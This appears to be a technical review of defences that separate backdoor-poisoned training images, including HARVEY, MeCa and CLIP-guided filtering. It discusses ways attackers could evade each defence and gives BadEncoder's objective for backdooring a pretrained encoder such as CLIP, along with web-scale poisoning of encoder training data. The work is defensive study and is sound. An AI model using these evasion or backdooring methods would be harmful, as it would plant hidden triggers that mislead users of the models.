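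Instead of using verified seeds, the defence assumes that after a few epochs, poisoned images produce more confident predictions than clean ones. The researchers tested poisoning rates of 10% to 50% but did not test any attack designed against the method. They note that the Victim learns the trigger better as the poisoning rate rises, so rates below 10% would be a harder test.

### Learning the poison instead of the clean data

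HARVEY, the defence in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, relies more heavily on the premise. DBD and D-ST try to collect clean examples, but the paper argues that poisoned examples are easier to collect, because a network can recognise them by learning one simple pattern, while recognising clean examples requires it to learn ten classes.

1. Train a network on all the given labels for 20 epochs, and take the half of the images with the lowest loss as the first suspect set.
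2. Start a new network and repeat the following for 20 rounds. Train for ten epochs on the suspect set, then raise the loss for one epoch on the images that the last split put on the clean side. Split the whole training set again with the updated network. The half of the poisoned side with the lowest loss becomes the next suspect set.
3. Take everything that the last network puts on the poisoned side and split it once more with the network from the first round.
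4. Delete the images that are still on the poisoned side, and train the final network on all the others in the ordinary way.

In the worked case, the first suspect set of 25,000 images could contain all 2,500 poisoned ones, which would double their share from 5% to 10%. Each further round raises the share, strengthens the backdoor and makes the network worse at the ordinary task.

The third step is necessary because the last network is strongly biased toward the target class. It might give the label "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a real cat, which is then put on the poisoned side. The first-round network might give that label a probability of 0.3 for the real cat and 0.98 for a stamped frog, so the defender can return the cat to the clean side. Clean accuracy fell when the researchers used a network from the ninth round for this step.

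HARVEY splits the data with the reverse term of the symmetric loss. If $p_y$ is the probability of the given label, the term and the rule are

$$L_{\text{RCE}}=C(1-p_y),\qquad \text{poisoned if } L_{\text{RCE}}<\tfrac{C}{2},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The defender therefore treats an image as poisoned when the backdoored network gives its label a probability above one half.

The evidence for this choice of loss, which the paper presents as one of its main findings, is weaker than it looks. Cross-entropy ranks the images in the same order, so the two losses differ only in where a threshold falls. The researchers set the cross-entropy threshold for their comparison at 5.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.007. Many clean images have a higher probability than that, so the defender deleted them, and accuracy under WaNet fell from 93.56% to 84.07%. A cross-entropy threshold of 0.69 would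 have produced the same split as HARVEY's rule.

With HARVEY, six attacks on ResNet-18 succeeded between 0.49% and 1.22% of the time on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. On a much smaller network, where D-ST had mostly failed, the attack success rates were between 0.30% and 1.83%. On unpoisoned data, HARVEY reached 93.79% accuracy, compared with 93.87% for ordinary training. A run took 57 minutes, compared with 31 minutes for ordinary training and more than 19 hours for DBD.

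HARVEY removes nearly all the poisoned images, but it also removes clean ones. Under the blended attack, it deleted all 5,000 poisoned images and about 2,200 clean ones. Under WaNet, it missed about 73 poisoned images, but the attack succeeded only 1.22% of the time. In tests by Wang, Karami and colleagues, 32 missed images had been enough for BadNets to succeed. The HARVEY researchers included WaNet's additional warped images with correct labels, which may have counteracted the remaining poison.

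HARVEY uses neither self-supervised pretraining nor pseudo-labels. Pseudo-labelling adds little once nearly all the poisoned examples are removed. When the researchers trained the final network with MixMatch on both parts of the split data, attack success rates fell to between 0.07% and 0.48% in four tests, but final training took six times as long.

HARVEY relies on the assumption that whatever a network learns most easily is poison. In the adaptive test, the attacker tries to exploit this by adding something else that is easy to learn. The attacker replaces some clean images with copies of a single airplane picture, so that they form a cluster as prominent as the poison. No attack then succeeded more than 2.57% of the time, but accuracy dropped to between 88.12% and 92.34%, because the split deleted more clean images and the copies had left fewer different pictures to learn from.

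### Predictions that hardly move

*Mellivora Capensis*, or MeCa, starts from a different signal. The defender replaces a random patch of an image with a pattern computed to mislead the network, then measures how far the prediction moves:

$$D(x)=\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\hat x)\big)=\sum_k f_k(x)\log\frac{f_k(x)}{f_k(\hat x)}.$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $\hat x$ is the image with the patch. Suppose only two classes matter. For a frog image stamped with the trigger, the probability of "cat" falls from 0.98 to 0.95, so $D$ is 0.01. For a clean frog image, the probability of "frog" falls from 0.90 to 0.40, so $D$ is 0.55. The trigger keeps the first prediction at "cat" as long as the patch doesn't cover it.

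D-ST assumes that the features of poisoned images move more than those of clean ones, which sounds like the opposite of MeCa's assumption. The two are compatible because the methods change the image differently. D-ST rotates the whole image, which disrupts many triggers, whereas MeCa's patch usually leaves the trigger intact. The patch would always cover part of a trigger that spans the whole image, but the rest of the trigger could still be enough to work.

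MeCa uses this signal only to find a small number of clean images.

1. Train a network on everything, and select the images whose predictions move most.
2. Unlearn their labels, train again on the other images, and repeat with a growing selection. Accuracy falls, and the backdoor becomes stronger.
3. Treat every image whose given label the network now gets wrong as clean, and train a new network on these images.
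4. If desired, let the new network relabel the remaining images, and fine-tune it on the complete set.

Before the optional fourth step, four of five standard attacks on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning never succeeded. The fifth, SIG, which adds faint stripes to correctly labelled images, succeeded 2.64% of the time. Accuracy averaged 85.14%, compared with 87.12% without a defence. Relabelling raised accuracy and lowered SIG's success rate to 0.22%.

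Many of the rates are exactly 0.00%, which is lower than ordinary errors should produce. A network that misclassifies 15% of images and spreads its errors evenly should assign about 1.7% of the other classes' images to the target class. The third step may remove most real members of the target class, as happens in HARVEY before its extra split, so that the new network rarely predicts that class. Such a network could still classify up to 90% of CIFAR-10 correctly, and none of MeCa's accuracies on that dataset is higher. Accuracy on the target class alone would show whether this happened. Weak training is another reason for caution, since the undefended networks were about seven points less accurate than is usual for ResNet-18.

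The paper supports its signal with a theorem about a simplified model, which predicts by averaging the labels of the training images and gives nearby images more weight. Write $Q(x,z)$ for the weight of training image $z$ when the model classifies $x$. A perturbed poisoned image keeps the target label if

$$\sum_{\text{poisoned }z}Q(\hat x,z)\;\ge\sum_{\text{clean }z}Q(\hat x,z).$$

The theorem covers the limit in which poisoned images become as numerous as clean ones. The worked example has 47,500 clean images and 2,500 poisoned ones, so a poisoned image would need, on average, 19 times the weight of a clean one to make up the difference. The theorem doesn't establish whether poisoned images have that much weight, so the evidence for the signal comes from the experiments.

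MeCa's tests of adaptive attacks use three existing attacks, including Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch by Qi and colleagues. None succeeded on CIFAR-10. However, these attacks were designed to evade detectors that look for separate clusters, not MeCa. The settings also made two of them easier to detect, because the tests relabelled about 2,500 images instead of the original 150 and used correctly labelled images containing the trigger at a rate of only 1%.

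An attacker who knew about MeCa would try to make poisoned predictions as fragile as clean ones. The attacker might design the backdoor to require several faint pieces of a trigger at once, so that a patch over any piece changes the prediction. The backdoor would then also be more fragile in use.

### Using two signals

*Bi-perspective Splitting Defense* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines two signals because each can fail on different images. The first comes from open-set recognition, which tests whether an input belongs to any known class, and reflects what the image seems to show. The second comes from the losses of an auxiliary "altruistic" model and reflects how hard the image is to learn. For example, a clean frog image that is hard to learn can have an unusual loss but still look like a frog.

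The defence also uses the target label, which Shen and colleagues consider easier to obtain than clean examples. It therefore assumes that the attack has a target class the defender can infer, instead of relying on seeds. An attack that relabels each class as the next one would test this assumption, because it has no single target.

Shen and colleagues report an average gain of more than 20% over existing defences in a score called the defence effectiveness rating. In its usual form, the rating is

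$$\text{DER}=\tfrac12\big(\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ACC}})+1\big),$$

where the two differences are the falls in attack success rate and clean accuracy. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 99% to 1% and costs two points of accuracy scores 0.98. A large average gain can therefore come mostly from a few attacks that the rival defences miss completely.

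*Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation* (2025) points out that poisoned images can lie within the normal range of clean data, where a test for outliers misses them. Its defence therefore splits the data using backdoored models together with a benign one, then isolates the poisoned part in a trap. Cluster Segregation Concealment (April 2026) isolates clusters that appear early in training, so it also depends on when the network learns the poison.

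### Do the retests of older defences match?

The new papers report that older defences often fail, and their settings explain some of the failures. The table compares attack success rates against DBD on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

| Attack | Huang and colleagues | *The Victim and The Beneficiary* | *Two Sides of the Same Coin* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.96% | 3.06% | 14.65% |
| Blended | 1.73% | 3.78% | 99.91% |
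| WaNet | 0.39% | 0.11% | 15.27% |
| Input-aware | – | 17.56% | 83.23% |
| Label-consistent | 0.34% | 91.08% | 100% |

Huang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data in the dirty-label attacks and ran SimCLR for 100 epochs. Both retests poisoned 10%, and *Two Sides of the Same Coin* ran SimCLR for 1,000 epochs. It also poisoned half of the target class in the label-consistent attack, twice the original share. Both retests changed the original experiment, so they don't show that the original results were wrong.

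The retests also had conflicting results for the blended attack. Both used the same cartoon at the same opacity, but the attack succeeded 3.78% of the time in one and 99.91% in the other. Both also used the higher poisoning rate, so that alone cannot explain the difference. Longer pretraining alone seems insufficient too, because Gao and colleagues also ran SimCLR for 1,000 epochs and measured 0.7% attack success at the lower poisoning rate. The two changes together might cause the failure, or the implementations might differ.

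In the original test of the blended attack, DBD's clean pool contained 6 poisoned images. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, it contained about 2,900, more than the 2,500 expected from a random choice. The head must have fit the poisoned images more easily than clean ones, so the failure began in the frozen features, which already carried the trigger. There is some reason to trust this retest, because its results on traffic signs agree with those of Gao and colleagues. In both, the blended and input-aware attacks defeated DBD, while BadNets, WaNet and the label-consistent attack did not.

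The settings match more closely for anti-backdoor learning. With the original small network and poisoning rate, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* measured an average attack success rate of 5.54% over six attacks, close to the 7.69% that Li, Koren and colleagues had reported over ten. Accuracy fell from 89.64% to 82.82%, whereas the original work had reported a slight gain. The paper also tried six values of one setting and kept the best result, as the original work had done.

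Anti-backdoor learning looks much worse when it isn't tuned for each attack. In *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, the input-aware attack succeeded against it 94.21% of the time, compared with 6.32% in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* on the same type of network. *Mellivora Capensis* attributes such disagreements to different settings, and uses the same settings for every attack because a defender doesn't know which attack to expect. In its tests, WaNet succeeded against anti-backdoor learning 88.57% of the time. Testing with fixed settings is the fairer measure of practical use, provided the settings are reasonable.

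*Two Sides of the Same Coin* retested D-ST with the original pool sizes, loss weight and type of network. The blended attack still succeeded more than half the time, so the original claims for D-ST conflict with the retest more clearly than those for the other two older defences.

### Poison that is slow to learn

Clean-label poison alone doesn't defeat the shared premise, because these defences look for a pattern that is easy to learn, and a correctly labelled image can also contain one. SIG succeeded 0.17% of the time against *The Victim and The Beneficiary* and 2.64% against MeCa, and the label-consistent attack succeeded 0.49% of the time against HARVEY. The pixel changes that Turner and colleagues use in the label-consistent attack even help the defender, because they make the trigger easier to learn than the object in the image.

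However, these attacks were strong. HARVEY's test and MeCa's test of SIG each poisoned half of the target class. A clean-label attack with fewer poisoned images, or with a trigger that resembles ordinary features of the target class, would be harder to separate.

A trigger that the network learns slowly threatens the premise more directly. One example is the small-gradient trigger of Gao and colleagues, which defeated DBD but not ASD. Neither *The Victim and The Beneficiary* nor the papers on HARVEY and MeCa tested against it.

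HARVEY's own experiments suggest that such triggers can make poisoned images harder to separate. Like anti-backdoor learning, HARVEY stops training from pushing an image's loss below a set level. When the researchers raised that level from 0.01 to 0.02, the network learned the changing triggers of WaNet and the input-aware attack less well. The unlearning step then put more of the poisoned images on the clean side, especially under the input-aware attack.

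A small amount of poison may have a similar effect. At 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, three epochs of training present the network with 15,000 stamped images, counting repeats. With the 150 mislabelled images of Qi and colleagues, the total would be 450. The Victim might not have learned the trigger by the end of its warm-up, but the Beneficiary trains for 200 epochs and has much longer to learn it.

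The attacker's trigger must also be hard enough to learn that the detector's network misses it, but easy enough that the final network learns it. HARVEY leaves the attacker little room, because its second network trains for 200 epochs on increasingly concentrated poison, while the final network trains for only 100. But if the first splits put most of the poison on the clean side, the later rounds would concentrate something other than poison.

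HARVEY can also make the reverse mistake and delete clean images that are easy to learn. In the indistinguishability example, if a network learned the animal shelter's logo easily, HARVEY would probably delete the shelter's cat images. The repeated airplane shows how this reduces accuracy even when it doesn't allow a backdoor.

### Trusting an encoder from elsewhere

A defender can avoid the premise by judging the images with an encoder that was not trained on the suspect data. *Mellivora Capensis* gives similar advice for training itself, which is to fine-tune a pretrained model. It suggests that poisoned data cannot easily plant a backdoor in a network that starts from good weights.

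*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* uses CLIP, the model trained to match images with captions, as a "weak but clean classifier". CLIP can classify images without training on the defender's classes. The defender writes a short description $t_c$ of each class and compares its features with those of the image:

$$p_c(x)=\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(\phi(x),\psi(t_c))/\tau)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\text{sim}(\phi(x),\psi(t_{c'}))/\tau)}.$$

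Here $\phi$ is CLIP's image encoder, $\psi$ is its text encoder, and $\tau$ is the temperature. If the image's similarity is 0.30 to "a photo of a frog" and 0.26 to "a photo of a cat", then with $\tau=0.01$ and only these two classes, CLIP gives "frog" a probability of about 98%, without using the suspect labels.

The defence combines CLIP with a network trained on the suspect data, because each fails on a different kind of attack. The probabilities below are invented examples of what each model might assign to the given label.

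| Image and given label | CLIP | Network trained on the suspect data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean frog, "frog" | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Stamped frog, "cat" | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Unaltered frog, falsely labelled "cat" | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Stamped cat, "cat" | 0.80 | 0.99 |

CLIP identifies both false labels, including the one on an unaltered image, which has no visible trigger for the other network to detect. The stamped cat is harder to catch because its label is correct and agrees with CLIP's output. Only the suspect network's greater confidence distinguishes it from a clean image. According to the paper, too, relying less on labels doesn't keep out clean-label poison, and methods that examine a suspicious model are weaker against attacks that change only labels.

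Some 2026 work on data curation uses CLIP together with DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on images without labels. Because their training data differ, each encoder can be used to check the other, although both could perform poorly on images unlike anything on the web, such as specialised medical scans.

The defender must now trust whoever supplied the encoder. BadEncoder, by Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), shows what a malicious supplier could do. The attacker starts with a clean encoder $\phi$ and trains an altered copy $\phi'$. With $r$ for a reference picture of the target class and $G(x)$ for an image with the trigger, the attacker maximises the average of

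$$\text{sim}\big(\phi'(G(x)),\phi'(r)\big)+\lambda_1\,\text{sim}\big(\phi'(r),\phi(r)\big)+\lambda_2\,\text{sim}\big(\phi'(x),\phi(x)\big).$$

The first term moves the features of every stamped image toward those of the reference picture. The other two keep the features of the reference picture and of clean images unchanged, so the encoder works normally in ordinary tests. A user who trains a classifier on this encoder's features still gets a backdoor, even if the training data is clean. Jia, Liu and Gong also demonstrated the attack on a copy of CLIP's image encoder, so the size of CLIP's original training set does not protect it against later tampering.

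An altered encoder can defeat a defence that uses it only if the attacker uses the same trigger in the encoder and the poisoned training images. Suppose those images show frogs stamped with a square and labelled "cat". If the encoder was altered to respond to a star, it still groups the stamped frogs with other frogs, and their false labels stand out. If it was altered to respond to the square, it places them among the cats, and the defender accepts the label.

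This makes the attack harder than poisoning one dataset, but it doesn't require a malicious supplier. The attack on CLIP in *Noisy Alignment* suggests that anyone who can put images and captions on the web may be able to poison the data the supplier uses to train the encoder. The same person could also publish images with the same trigger for the defender to collect.
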